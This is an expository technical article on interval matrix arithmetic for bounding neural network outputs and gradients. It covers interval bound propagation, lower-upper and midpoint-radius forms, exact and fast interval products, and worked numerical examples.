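# Interval matrix arithmetic for bounding neural network computations

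## What an interval matrix is and why neural networks need one

An interval matrix is a matrix in which every entry is a range instead of a single number. Interval matrix arithmetic adds and multiplies such matrices. Each result is another interval matrix, whose ranges contain every value that entries within the original ranges could produce. Mathematicians developed the technique in the 1950s and 1960s, largely to keep track of errors in computer calculations. It suits neural networks because most of a network's computation is matrix arithmetic, and because people who rely on a network often need to know how it could behave across a whole set of cases.

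The basic step of a neural network is a layer, which multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b to give Wx + b. This has one value when x, W and b are exact, but infinitely many possible values if each entry of x, W or both can lie anywhere between two limits. It is then useful to know the lowest and highest values that each entry of Wx + b can take.

Testing a sample of inputs, however large, can miss the worst one. For some quantities it is enough to check the corner matrices, in which every entry is at its lower or upper limit, but an n × n matrix has 2^(n²) of these, which is usually far too many to check. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, put the number above 10^30 for a quadrotor model with ten state variables. Interval arithmetic avoids this enumeration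 by calculating with the limits directly.

### Where the bounds come from

The most familiar source of intervals is an uncertain input. Someone may have tampered slightly with an image, or a sensor may be accurate only to a certain tolerance. The usual model takes a known input x0 and lets each entry change by at most a small ε. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), which concerns training networks to withstand such changes, uses this model. Text takes a little more work because a language model reads each word as a vector. In one set-up, *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses the smallest box that contains the vectors of a word and up to eight near-synonyms. At full size, the boxes for a text cover every combination of these substitutions.

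*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses input boxes to explain predictions, a task that involves no attacker. A SHAP value measures how much one input feature contributed to an output. Computing it exactly requires a calculation for every subset of the other features, but bounds over a box cover many subsets at once.

Weights can be uncertain too, sometimes on purpose. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for a region around a model's current weights in which every setting still meets a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. The model can then be updated safely, without losing what the requirement protects, as long as its weights stay inside the region. In the simplest version, the region is a box with one interval per weight, and proving the box safe means bounding the network's output for every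 weight setting in it.

A third source is the training data. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) bound the weights that a training run could have produced if somebody had altered, removed or replaced up to n of the examples. Training starts from one fixed set of weights, so the intervals start with zero width. Each step can widen them, and the run ends with an interval for each weight. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses intervals of this kind as the network's weights and passes a test input through it. This bounds how much the loss (the measure of error) on that input can differ between models trained on two variants of the data, each at most k examples away from the original.

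### Intervals, interval matrices and their two forms

An interval [a, b] is the set of all real numbers from a to b, with a ≤ b. An interval matrix is the set of all matrices A that lie between a lower matrix A^L and an upper matrix A^U, meaning that A^L ≤ A ≤ A^U holds in every entry. The definition also covers vectors, which are matrices with one column. An ordinary matrix is the special case in which A^L = A^U.

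The entries of an interval matrix vary independently, so any permitted value of one entry can occur with any permitted value of another. An interval matrix cannot represent the fact that two entries always rise and fall together. This limitation reduces the computation needed, but it also causes much of the lost precision.

There are two common ways to write an interval matrix down. The lower-upper form stores the two bounds, [A^L, A^U]. The midpoint-radius form stores a midpoint matrix m and a non-negative radius matrix r, and stands for m ± r in every entry. To get from bounds to midpoint and radius, compute

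m = (A^L + A^U) / 2 and r = (A^U − A^L) / 2,

and to get back, compute

A^L = m − r and A^U = m + r.

Both forms take two numbers per entry, and in exact arithmetic they describe the same set. On a computer, converting between them introduces rounding errors, so the conversion takes some care. The lower-upper form is also called "infimum-supremum", and the midpoint is also called the "centre".

The relative precision of an interval measures how wide it is relative to the size of the numbers in it. It is the interval's radius divided by the absolute value of its midpoint, or 1 by convention if the interval contains zero. Rump (1999) introduced the measure in *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic* because the tightness of a fast interval product depends on it.

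### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, one layer of two units and a single output. The weight matrix W has rows (1, −2) and (3, 1), and there are no biases. The first input x1 lies in [0, 1] and the second, x2, in [−1, 1]. The layer therefore computes

z1 = x1 − 2·x2 and z2 = 3·x1 + x2.

Each unit then applies ReLU, the function max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output weights are v = (1, −1), so the network returns

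y = max(0, z1) − max(0, z2).

In a second version of the example, every weight, including the output weights, can also vary by ±0.1. The table gives all of that version's quantities in both forms.

| Quantity | Lower-upper form | Midpoint-radius form | Relative precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | [0, 1] | 0.5 ± 0.5 | 1 |
| x2 | [−1, 1] | 0 ± 1 | 1 |
| W, row 1, column 1 | [0.9, 1.1] | 1 ± 0.1 | 0.1 |
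| W, row 1, column 2 | [−2.1, −1.9] | −2 ± 0.1 | 0.05 |
| W, row 2, column 1 | [2.9, 3.1] | 3 ± 0.1 | 0.033 |
| W, row 2, column 2 | [0.9, 1.1] | 1 ± 0.1 | 0.1 |
| v, first entry | [0.9, 1.1] | 1 ± 0.1 | 0.1 |
| v, second entry | [−1.1, −0.9] | −1 ± 0.1 | 0.1 |

### Too wide is allowed, too narrow is not

With exact weights, z1 ranges from −2, at the input (0, 1), to 3, at (1, −1), and z2 ranges from −1 to 4. An enclosure is an interval matrix that contains every result an operation can produce, so [−2, 3] and [−1, 4] together form an enclosure of the layer's output. They also form the hull, which is the smallest enclosure. The pair [−10, 10] and [−10, 10] is also an enclosure, but its bounds are much looser than necessary. The interval [−2, 2.9] is not an enclosure of z1, because the input (1, −1) gives 3.

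Even the hull contains points that no input produces. The point (3, 4) lies in the hull, but the layer never outputs it, because z1 = 3 occurs only at the input (1, −1), where z2 = 2. The layer's outputs fill a parallelogram of area 14 inside a square of area 25. Harapanahalli and colleagues instead call any enclosing interval matrix an "interval hull" and refer to the hull in the sense above as the "smallest" one.

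An operation is sound if it always returns an enclosure. Rump requires this of every implementation of interval arithmetic. For any a in the first interval and b in the second, the result of combining them must lie in the computed interval. A sequence of sound operations is also sound, because if the first result contains the true value, applying a sound second operation to it gives an interval that contains the next true value, and so on to the end of the network.

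An enclosure may be too wide but must not leave out any reachable value, because people typically use the bounds to prove claims such as that an output never exceeds some limit. If the upper end of the enclosure stays below the limit, so does every possible output. Excess width only makes the proof harder to get, but an interval that leaves out a reachable value might leave out the one that breaks the limit. Sosnin and colleagues call a verification method sound if it declares a claim true only when it is true, and complete if it confirms every true claim. Interval methods are sound but incomplete, because when the enclosure crosses the limit, the claim may still hold and the calculation is inconclusive.

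Width beyond the hull often comes from the way a formula is written. *Interval Linear Algebra and Computational Complexity* (Horáček, Hladík and Černý, 2016) gives an example with x in [−2, 1]. The square x² lies in [0, 4], but multiplying the intervals for x·x gives [−2, 4], because interval arithmetic treats the two factors as separate unknowns and allows −2 times 1. This loss is called dependency. If each variable occurs only once in an expression, interval arithmetic returns the smallest possible interval.

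The overestimation factor is the radius of the computed enclosure divided by the radius of the hull. For a matrix, Rump takes the largest factor over all entries. A factor of 1 means the enclosure equals the hull. In the example of the square, the hull has radius 2 and the computed interval has radius 3, so the factor is 1.5.

Whether an overestimation factor matters depends on the question. Harapanahalli and colleagues needed to show that a certain quantity never rises above zero, which would prove that nearby trajectories of a controlled system draw together. In a one-dimensional illustration, they wrote the quantity in two algebraically equal ways. The multiplied-out formula gave the enclosure [−5.75, 1.5], and the factored one gave [−5, 0]. Both enclosures are correct, but only the second shows that the quantity never rises above zero. The second is also the hull, so the first has an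 overestimation factor of only 1.45, which is still enough to make the proof fail. Rump gave a similar warning in 1999 that a ratio of radii may be the wrong measure when the main task is to exclude zero.

### Origins

Teruo Sunaga developed interval arithmetic in a 1956 master's thesis at the University of Tokyo and published a summary in *Theory of an interval algebra and its application to numerical analysis* (1958). The thesis was handwritten in Japanese and, according to Rump's *Fast Interval Matrix Multiplication* (2011), received no attention. Citing a private communication, Anguelov and Markov report in *60th Anniversary of the Seminal Paper on Interval Analysis and Computations* (2018) that the 1958 paper soon reached the numerical analyst George Forsythe and his doctoral student Ramon Moore. Moore's 1962 dissertation at Stanford and 1966 book *Interval Analysis* made the subject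 widely known, and an IEEE standard for interval arithmetic followed in 2015. Sunaga had used midpoints and radii, while Moore and most later researchers preferred lower and upper bounds, which give tighter products. Rump's 1999 paper gave the midpoint-radius form a speed advantage by expressing interval matrix operations entirely through ordinary matrix routines, which computer makers had already optimized. Researchers who verify neural networks took up interval methods around 2018. Xie and Alanwar credit Moore's book and two papers from that year, by groups around Sven Gowal and Matthew Mirman. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, Rump's algorithm entered the field in 2020 through work on Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are probability distributions, and then spread to explanation methods, control and continual learning.

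### The matrix work inside a network

In the forward pass, which computes the network's output from its input, each layer multiplies its input by W, adds b, applies a function such as ReLU to every entry, and passes the result to the next layer. Interval bound propagation (IBP) performs the same steps on intervals to get bounds on the output. Xie and Alanwar write that IBP underlies most certified training, which includes such bounds in the training objective. They add that their own guarantees hold for the network in exact real arithmetic, but not for a deployed one that rounds to 32-bit numbers.

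The backward pass is the part of training that computes gradients, meaning the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights and biases. It applies the chain rule from the last layer back to the first, and at each layer it does three things:

- It multiplies the incoming gradient, entry by entry, by the slope of the activation function. For ReLU the slope is 1 where z is positive and 0 where z is negative.
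- It multiplies the result by the layer's input, written as a row, which gives the gradient for W.
- It multiplies the same result by the transpose of W, which gives the gradient to hand to the layer before.

A training step then subtracts a small multiple of the average gradient from the weights. Sosnin and colleagues bound the gradient for each example by replacing each ordinary operation with its interval version. This requires only interval addition, subtraction, element-wise multiplication and matrix multiplication, plus rules for the activation and loss functions. They use separate procedures to bound the average over a batch, because a plain interval sum would not account for the limit of n changed examples and would give needlessly wide bounds.

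Most of the arithmetic in a neural network layer is matrix multiplication. Multiplying an m × n matrix by an n × p matrix takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions for each of the m·p entries of the result, or about 2mnp operations. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs and a batch of 100 examples, this is about 200 million operations, while adding the biases takes 100,000. For large matrices, we can therefore estimate the work an interval method requires by counting its matrix products, where one matrix product is an ordinary floating-point multiplication of two matrices of the given sizes.

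## Addition, element-wise multiplication and multiplication by a known matrix

Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for addition, subtraction, scaling, element-wise multiplication and multiplication by a known matrix, meaning that every entry of the computed enclosure equals the matching entry of the hull. The bounds are exact because each entry of the result uses any one uncertain number only once, so no dependency arises within the operation. The product of two uncertain matrices can also be bounded exactly, but the fast methods give somewhat looser bounds.

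### Addition, subtraction and scaling

To add two interval matrices, add the lower bounds to each other and the upper bounds to each other:

A + B = [A^L + B^L, A^U + B^U].

A sum can only grow when one of its terms grows. No permitted pair of matrices can therefore give less than A^L + B^L or more than A^U + B^U in any entry, and the two lower matrices and the two upper matrices reach exactly these values. In midpoint-radius form, the midpoints add and so do the radii:

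(m_A ± r_A) + (m_B ± r_B) = (m_A + m_B) ± (r_A + r_B).

Adding two interval matrices takes two ordinary additions per entry, whether the intervals are stored as lower and upper bounds or as midpoints and radii (Nguyen, Revol and Théveny, 2012, *Tradeoffs between Accuracy and Efficiency for Optimized and Parallel Interval Matrix Multiplication*). Adding an exact matrix, such as a known bias, takes only one in midpoint-radius form, because the radius doesn't change. One addition is also enough when both intervals are centred on zero, because the lower bound of the sum is the upper bound with its sign reversed (Nguyen, 2010, *Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication*).

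Subtraction crosses the bounds, because a difference is smallest when the first number is low and the second is high:

A − B = [A^L − B^U, A^U − B^L].

*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), a description of a verification tool, lists addition together with an "opposite" rule, −[a, b] = [−b, −a]. Applying the opposite rule to B and then adding gives the same crossed formula. In midpoint-radius form the midpoints subtract, but the radii still add:

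(m_A ± r_A) − (m_B ± r_B) = (m_A − m_B) ± (r_A + r_B).

Since the radii add, uncertainty never cancels, and A − A is not zero unless A is exact. If x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is 0, but [0, 1] − [0, 1] is [−1, 1]. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) implements this as a network in which one node computes −x and the next adds it to x. The output is 0 for every input, yet the bounds for inputs in [0, 1] are [−1, 1], because the last node receives two intervals without the information that both come from the same x. This is dependency again, and the remedy is to simplify the formula before substituting intervals.

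Multiplying by a known number c scales both bounds, and a negative c also swaps them:

c·A = [c·A^L, c·A^U] if c ≥ 0, and c·A = [c·A^U, c·A^L] if c < 0.

For example, −2·[1, 3] is [−6, −2]. The midpoint-radius form, c·m ± |c|·r, works for either sign of c. The endpoint and midpoint-radius forms each take two multiplications per entry.

A training step combines scaling with subtraction. With weights θ, an average gradient Δ and a small positive multiplier α, the new weights lie in

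[θ^L − α·Δ^U, θ^U − α·Δ^L].

A weight in [0.9, 1.1] with a gradient in [−1, 3] and α = 0.1 moves to [0.6, 1.2]. The new radius is the old radius plus α times the radius of the gradient, here 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Sosnin and colleagues apply this update at every step, so a weight's interval can widen but never narrow.

### Element-wise multiplication

The element-wise product A ∘ B multiplies the entries that stand in the same position, so it is enough to know how to multiply one interval by another. The rule is to compute four products,

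a^L·b^L, a^L·b^U, a^U·b^L and a^U·b^U,

and to take the smallest as the lower bound and the largest as the upper bound. To see why this is exact, hold b fixed. The product ab is then a straight line in a, so its lowest and highest values over [a^L, a^U] occur at the ends. With a fixed at either end, the product is a straight line in b, and the same argument applies again. The extremes therefore occur at two of the four corners, and every corner is a permitted pair.

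The four-product rule takes four multiplications and six comparisons per entry. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) uses it to bound how strongly a network's output responds to each input. The paper also tries all four combinations of endpoints for addition. This gives correct bounds but takes twice as many additions as necessary, since the smallest sum always comes from the two lower bounds and the largest from the two upper bounds.

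The signs of the factors determine which corners can give the minimum and maximum of the product. In this table, "mixed" means that an interval has zero in its interior.

| | b ≤ 0 | b mixed | b ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 0 | [a^U·b^U, a^L·b^L] | [a^L·b^U, a^L·b^L] | [a^L·b^U, a^U·b^L] |
| a mixed | [a^U·b^L, a^L·b^L] | [min(a^L·b^U, a^U·b^L), max(a^L·b^L, a^U·b^U)] | [a^L·b^U, a^U·b^U] |
| a ≥ 0 | [a^U·b^L, a^L·b^U] | [a^U·b^L, a^U·b^U] | [a^L·b^L, a^U·b^U] |

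Eight of the nine cases take two multiplications, and the ninth, where both intervals are mixed, takes four. In *On an Expression for the Midpoint and the Radius of the Product*, Mayer (2012) also derives the midpoint and radius for each case, and has to split the ninth into four subcases. Nguyen cautions that testing signs is itself slow. The shortcuts are therefore most useful where the signs are known in advance.

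The output of a ReLU is never negative, so the last column of the table covers any product of an uncertain weight w and a ReLU output a in [a^L, a^U]. The lower bound is w^L·a^L if w^L ≥ 0 and w^L·a^U otherwise, and the upper bound is w^U·a^U if w^U ≥ 0 and w^U·a^L otherwise. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (Faza, Wauters and colleagues, 2026) uses this simplification in networks with interval weights, trained to predict the range of a physical quantity. If one factor is centred on zero, say ±β, the product is ±max(|a^L|, |a^U|)·β, which needs only one multiplication.

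The ReLU slope that multiplies each gradient in the backward pass is a still easier factor. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) bounds it by applying the Heaviside function, which is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones, to both bounds of the unit's input z. There are three outcomes:

- If z^U < 0, the slope is 0, and the result is 0.
- If z^L > 0, the slope is 1, and the gradient passes through unchanged.
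- If z^L < 0 < z^U, the slope interval is [0, 1], and a gradient in [g^L, g^U] becomes [min(g^L, 0), max(g^U, 0)].

None of these requires a multiplication. With a slope in [0, 1], a gradient in [3, 5] becomes [0, 5], while one in [−2, 5] stays the same. The interval [0, 1] also contains slopes that a ReLU never has, such as 0.5, but they don't widen the result at this step, because the possible results are 0 and everything in [g^L, g^U], and the rule returns the smallest interval that contains them. Verification papers such as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) call a ReLU "unstable" when its input bounds straddle zero. Both units in the running example are unstable, since their inputs range over [−2, 3] and [−1, 4].

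### Products in midpoint-radius form

Midpoints and radii add neatly, but they do not multiply neatly. Write the two factors as m_a + δ and m_b + η, where |δ| ≤ r_a and |η| ≤ r_b. Their product is

m_a·m_b + δ·m_b + m_a·η + δ·η.

The last three terms are uncertain, and their sizes are at most

p = r_a·|m_b|, q = |m_a|·r_b and s = r_a·r_b.

The simple midpoint-radius formula adds these up and returns m_a·m_b ± (p + q + s). This interval is sound but usually too wide, because δ and η each occur in two terms, and the formula adds the maximum magnitudes of all three terms even when the terms can't reach them in the same direction at once. For example, when the midpoints are positive, the first two terms are lowest when δ = −r_a and η = −r_b, but then δ·η is positive.

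The exact formula shifts the midpoint and removes the smallest of the three numbers from the radius:

m = m_a·m_b + sign(m_a·m_b)·min(p, q, s) and r = p + q + s − min(p, q, s).

Rump quotes it from a textbook by Arnold Neumaier, with the radius written as the largest of p + s, q + s and p + q. This gives the same radius, because the largest sum of two of the three numbers is the one that leaves out the smallest.

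The proof is short. Assume that m_a and m_b are not negative, since reversing the sign of a factor only reverses the sign of the product. The upper bound comes from the two upper ends and equals m_a·m_b + p + q + s. The other three corners are

- m_a·m_b + p − q − s,
- m_a·m_b − p + q − s, and
- m_a·m_b − p − q + s.

Each of these equals m_a·m_b − (p + q + s) plus twice one of p, q and s. The lowest corner is therefore m_a·m_b − (p + q + s) + 2·min(p, q, s). The midpoint above is half the sum of the upper and lower bounds, and the radius is half their difference.

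Nguyen uses [0, 2]·[0, 4] to show the loss in the simple formula. The true range is [0, 8]. In midpoint-radius form the factors are 1 ± 1 and 2 ± 2, so p, q and s are all 2. The simple formula returns 2 ± 6, or [−4, 8], although two non-negative numbers cannot have a negative product. The exact formula returns 4 ± 4, or [0, 8]. The table also includes a gradient multiplied by a ReLU slope and two products that use intervals from the running example.

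| Product | p, q, s | Simple formula | Exact formula | Overestimation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2]·[0, 4] | 2, 2, 2 | [−4, 8] | [0, 8] | 1.5 |
| [0, 1]·[3, 5] | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | [−1, 5] | [0, 5] | 1.2 |
| [0.9, 1.1]·[2.9, 3.1] | 0.3, 0.1, 0.01 | [2.59, 3.41] | [2.61, 3.41] | 1.025 |
| [−1, 1]·[−2.1, −1.9] | 2, 0, 0.1 | [−2.1, 2.1] | [−2.1, 2.1] | 1 |

The excess radius is min(p, q, s). Since the smallest of three numbers is at most a third of their sum, the simple radius is at most 1.5 times the exact one. Rump proved this bound in 1999 by going through the sign cases. The worst case requires p = q = s, which occurs when each interval has one end at zero. For two intervals that do not contain zero and have relative precisions e and f, the ratio of the simple radius to the exact one is 1 + ef/(e + f). If both are known to within 1%, the simple formula overestimates the radius by 0.5%.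 The simple formula is exact whenever p, q or s is zero, which means that one factor is either known exactly or centred on zero.

Xie and Alanwar use the simple formula in layers like those in the Mamba language model. At each word, such a layer multiplies a running state by a decay factor between 0 and 1 and adds a new term. With the simple formula, this update needs no sign tests, but they prove that the resulting radius exceeds the exact one by r_a·min(r_h, |m_h|), where a is the decay factor and h is the state. This is min(p, q, s) again, because q cannot be smaller than s when a is never negative. For a small input perturbation ε, r_a and r_h are both roughly proportional to ε, so the excess shrinks like ε² and soon becomes negligible compared with the radius.

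Nguyen and colleagues count six multiplications for the exact formula as Neumaier wrote it, compared with four for the four-product rule in lower-upper form, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic. Computing p, q and s once and using them for both the midpoint and the radius reduces the count to four. The minimum is a bigger problem in a matrix product, because every entry of the result is a sum of many scalar products. Each of these would need its own minimum, which an ordinary matrix routine can't compute because it only multiplies and adds.

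### Activation functions and division

An increasing function f maps the interval [z^L, z^U] to [f(z^L), f(z^U)], because f takes its minimum and maximum over the interval at the endpoints. This rule requires two evaluations of f and covers ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. For a decreasing function, the result is [f(z^U), f(z^L)]. There is no equally simple rule for midpoints and radii, so an interval in midpoint-radius form must be converted back to lower-upper form before the activation is applied.

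Bounding a function that both falls and rises requires its values at the endpoints and at any turning point inside the interval. The layers that Xie and Alanwar study apply SiLU, which multiplies z by the sigmoid of z and has a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28. Over [−3, 1], its endpoint values are about −0.14 and 0.73, so an interval built from these alone is not an enclosure because it leaves out the values near the minimum. Using the minimum as the lower bound again gives the exact range, which is about [−0.28, 0.73].

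Division is multiplication by a reciprocal. If b^L and b^U have the same sign and neither is zero, then

1/[b^L, b^U] = [1/b^U, 1/b^L],

because 1/b decreases as b grows. In midpoint-radius form this is m/D ± r/D with D = m² − r². Rump and Mayer both define division only for divisors that exclude zero. If the interval has zero inside it, b can be arbitrarily small with either sign, and no bounded interval contains all the quotients. A divisor that merely comes close to zero is already troublesome, as 1/[0.01, 1] is [1, 100].

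Overestimation can also put zero in the divisor's interval when the true divisor is never zero. The previous section's interval for x·x was [−2, 4], so the divisor in 1/(x·x + 1) gets the interval [−1, 5] and the division fails, although the true divisor lies between 1 and 5. A separate rule for squares avoids this and gives [0.2, 1] for the quotient. People who write interval code therefore avoid division where they can, and otherwise arrange the formula so that the divisor's computed interval contains only positive numbers. A plain ReLU network doesn't need to divide by an uncertain number, but a normalization layer does, because it divides a vector by a measure of the vector's size.

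### Multiplying by a known matrix

In the most common use of IBP, the weights are known and only the input is uncertain. Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds of the input vector x. Output i of the layer Wx + b is the sum of W_ij·x_j over all j, plus b_i. Each x_j occurs once in this sum and varies independently of the others, so the minimum of the sum is the sum of the minimums of its terms. A term is smallest at x_j = l_j if its weight is positive and at x_j = u_j if its weight is negative.

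To write this with matrices, split W by sign. Let W⁺ keep the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, so that W = W⁺ + W⁻. The bounds on the layer's output are then

lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

Both bounds are exact, because setting each input coordinate to l_j or u_j, according to the sign of its weight, gives a point in the box that reaches the bound. The sign-split form takes four matrix products.

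The midpoint-radius form takes two. With m and r as the midpoint and radius of the input, the output is

(Wm + b) ± |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The two forms agree because |W| = W⁺ − W⁻. The upper end of the midpoint-radius form is

Wm + |W|r + b = W⁺(m + r) + W⁻(m − r) + b = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

and replacing r by −r gives the lower end in the same way. This is also the case s = 0 of the previous formulas, in which a factor with no radius makes the simple product exact.

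The output radius depends only on the input radii and the absolute values of the weights, so the signs of the weights, the bias and the input midpoint don't affect it. If every input has radius ε, the radius of output i is ε times the sum of the absolute weights in row i.

In the running example W has rows (1, −2) and (3, 1), and the inputs lie in [0, 1] and [−1, 1]. The input therefore has midpoint (0.5, 0) and radius (0.5, 1), and the calculation is

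- Wm = (0.5 − 0, 1.5 + 0) = (0.5, 1.5), and
- |W|r = (0.5 + 2, 1.5 + 1) = (2.5, 2.5).

The outputs are z1 = 0.5 ± 2.5, or [−2, 3], and z2 = 1.5 ± 2.5, or [−1, 4]. In the sign-split form, W⁺ has rows (1, 0) and (3, 1), W⁻ has rows (0, −2) and (0, 0), l = (0, −1) and u = (1, 1). The lower bound is (0, −1) + (−2, 0) = (−2, −1), and the upper bound is (1, 4) + (2, 0) = (3, 4). Computing Wl and Wu without the split would give (2, −1) and (−1, 4). The "lower" bound for z1 would then be 2 and its "upper" bound −1, because its second weight is negative.

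Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) made the midpoint-radius form the standard IBP layer in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They convert the input bounds to midpoint and radius, multiply by W and |W|, and convert back to bounds for the activation function. They considered the slight overhead of these conversions worthwhile because the matrix products take most of the computation. Faza and colleagues and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* still use the same equations in 2026. Other recent papers give the sign-split form, including *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026), which studies wireless image transmission. The two forms give the same bounds, at least in exact arithmetic, but differ in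 how much computation they need.

For the layer of the previous section, with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and a batch of 100 examples, one matrix product takes about 200 million operations, so the midpoint-radius form takes about 400 million and the sign-split form about 800 million. The conversions between forms add roughly 600,000, and computing |W| adds another million but is needed only once while the weights stay the same. Half of the multiplications in the sign-split form are by zero, since each weight appears in only one of W⁺ and W⁻, but an ordinary matrix routine performs them anyway. A program that picks the right endpoint for each weight cannot use an ordinary matrix routine, but it needs only two multiplications per weight, which matches the average of two operations that *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* gives for interval arithmetic.

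The rule also works for a batch of inputs, which forms an interval matrix, because it applies to each column separately. A convolution also multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results, so Gowal and colleagues bound it in the same way. A backward pass multiplies the gradient by the transpose of W to compute the gradient for the previous layer. If the weights are known, the radius of the result is the transpose of |W| times the radius of the gradient.

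### Exact entries do not make an exact set

The upper bounds for z1 and z2 are both exact, but the layer never outputs the corner (3, 4) because the weights on x2 have opposite signs in the two rows. The weight on x2 is −2 in the first row and 1 in the second, so z1 = 3 requires x2 = −1 and z2 = 4 requires x2 = 1.

Rump writes the midpoint-radius rule as an equality between the set of all possible products and the interval matrix. In general, this equality holds for each entry separately but not for the whole matrix. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a textbook, gives a clearer example, in which two ReLU units receive the same input from [0, 1]. Their outputs are always equal, so the reachable pairs form a diagonal of the unit square, while the enclosure is the whole square.

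The extra points start to matter at the next operation that combines the entries. For example, adding the intervals for z1 and z2 gives [−2, 3] + [−1, 4] = [−3, 7]. But z1 + z2 equals 4·x1 − x2, which ranges only from −1 to 5 over the input box. The computed interval has a radius of 5 and the hull has a radius of 3, so the overestimation factor is 1.67, even though each step was exact. For the same reason, interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for a network's first layer when the inputs vary independently, but generally not for later layers. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) attributes this loss of exactness to the dependencies between a layer's inputs, which interval arithmetic ignores.

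When two consecutive steps both multiply by known matrices, multiplying those matrices together first avoids the loss. In the example, the single row (4, −1) replaces computing z1 and z2 and then adding them. Gowal and colleagues do this at the end of a classifier, where the final layer computes one score per class, to check whether a wrong class can score higher than the right one. They combine the subtraction of the two scores with the last weight matrix and bound the difference directly, instead of bounding each score and then subtracting. This doesn't work when there is an activation function between the two steps, because the combined step is then no longer multiplication by a matrix.

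The choice of the first box matters for the same reason. Le and colleagues verify a decoder that receives an image as a series of complex numbers, which the radio channel has rotated by the same unknown angle. Giving every received coordinate its own interval treats this one rotation as many unrelated disturbances. They therefore describe the rotation with two uncertain numbers, which a known linear layer in front of the decoder maps to all the coordinates. Their verifier tracks linear relations between layers, so it can account for the shared rotation inside the decoder. For their largest decoder, this lowered the median guaranteed upper bound on the reconstruction error from 0.46 to 0.27.

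## Multiplying two interval matrices

If a layer's weights and inputs are both uncertain, bounding its output means multiplying two interval matrices. This also happens during training in the method of Sosnin and colleagues, because the first update can turn every weight into an interval. After that, each layer may need one such product in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

One method computes a single product exactly, but it runs slowly on ordinary hardware. Papers on neural networks, such as *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore use Rump's product, a midpoint-radius formula that takes three ordinary matrix products in exact arithmetic. Its radii can be up to 1.5 times the exact radii, but the excess is tiny when the relative uncertainty is small.

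### The hull of all products

Let A be any matrix in [A^L, A^U] and B any matrix in [B^L, B^U], where A has n columns and B has n rows. The target is the hull of all the products AB, the smallest interval matrix that contains every one of them. Entry (i, j) of AB is

A_i1·B_1j + A_i2·B_2j + … + A_in·B_nj.

The obvious way to bound this sum is to replace each multiplication and addition with its interval version. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) defines the interval matrix product this way. The four-product rule gives a range for each term A_ik·B_kj. Summing the n lower bounds gives the lower bound of the entry, and summing the n upper bounds gives its upper bound.

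In exact arithmetic the result is the hull, as Goldsztejn explains in *On the Exponentiation of Interval Matrices* (2009). The sum for entry (i, j) uses each entry of row i of A once and each entry of column j of B once, so its terms share no entries and can all take their lowest values at the same time. Choosing the entries that minimize each term gives a permitted row of A and a permitted column of B whose product equals the lower bound. The same argument shows that the upper bound is reached.

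As with known weights, the hull's bounds on each entry are exact, but the hull also contains matrices that are not the product of any permitted A and B. This happens because entries such as (1, 1) and (1, 2) both use row 1 of A, so they cannot always vary independently.

When the two factors are not independent, even the bounds on single entries are no longer exact. If both factors are the same uncertain matrix A, the entries of A² generally use some entries of A more than once, which makes the interval product too wide. According to Goldsztejn, a polynomial-time algorithm can still find the hull of A², but for A³ even an enclosure of fixed accuracy is NP-hard to compute. The same hardness holds for the number vWx, a two-layer network without activation functions, when the matrix W is known and the vectors v and x are uncertain. Computing the hull is therefore intractable in general once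 there are two products in a row.

### Why the exact method is slow

For the layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and a batch of 100 examples, the exact method multiplies 100 million pairs of intervals. Each pair takes four multiplications, six comparisons and two additions, which brings the total to 1.2 billion operations. An ordinary matrix product takes 200 million, so the arithmetic alone would make the exact method about six times slower.

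The gap is far larger in practice. In a test that Rump reported in 2011, the exact method took more than 1,200 times as long as one ordinary product of 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. Part of the delay came from switching the rounding mode inside the loop, but much of it came from giving up optimized software. Fast matrix multiplication relies on libraries that implement a standard called BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms) and that hardware makers tune for their own processors. These libraries split matrices into blocks that fit in fast memory, apply one instruction to several numbers at once and divide the work among processor cores. They can do this because the innermost step always multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total.

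The exact method needs a minimum and a maximum at that innermost step, which a BLAS routine cannot compute. Splitting the weight matrix by sign avoids them when the weights are known, and Nguyen extends this method to uncertain factors. If no entry of one factor has zero in its interior, eight ordinary matrix products give the hull, and four are enough if all that factor's entries are non-negative. The method fails when A_ik and B_kj both straddle zero, because the lower bound of their product is the smaller of A_ik^L·B_kj^U and A_ik^U·B_kj^L, and which one is smaller can change with every i, j and k.

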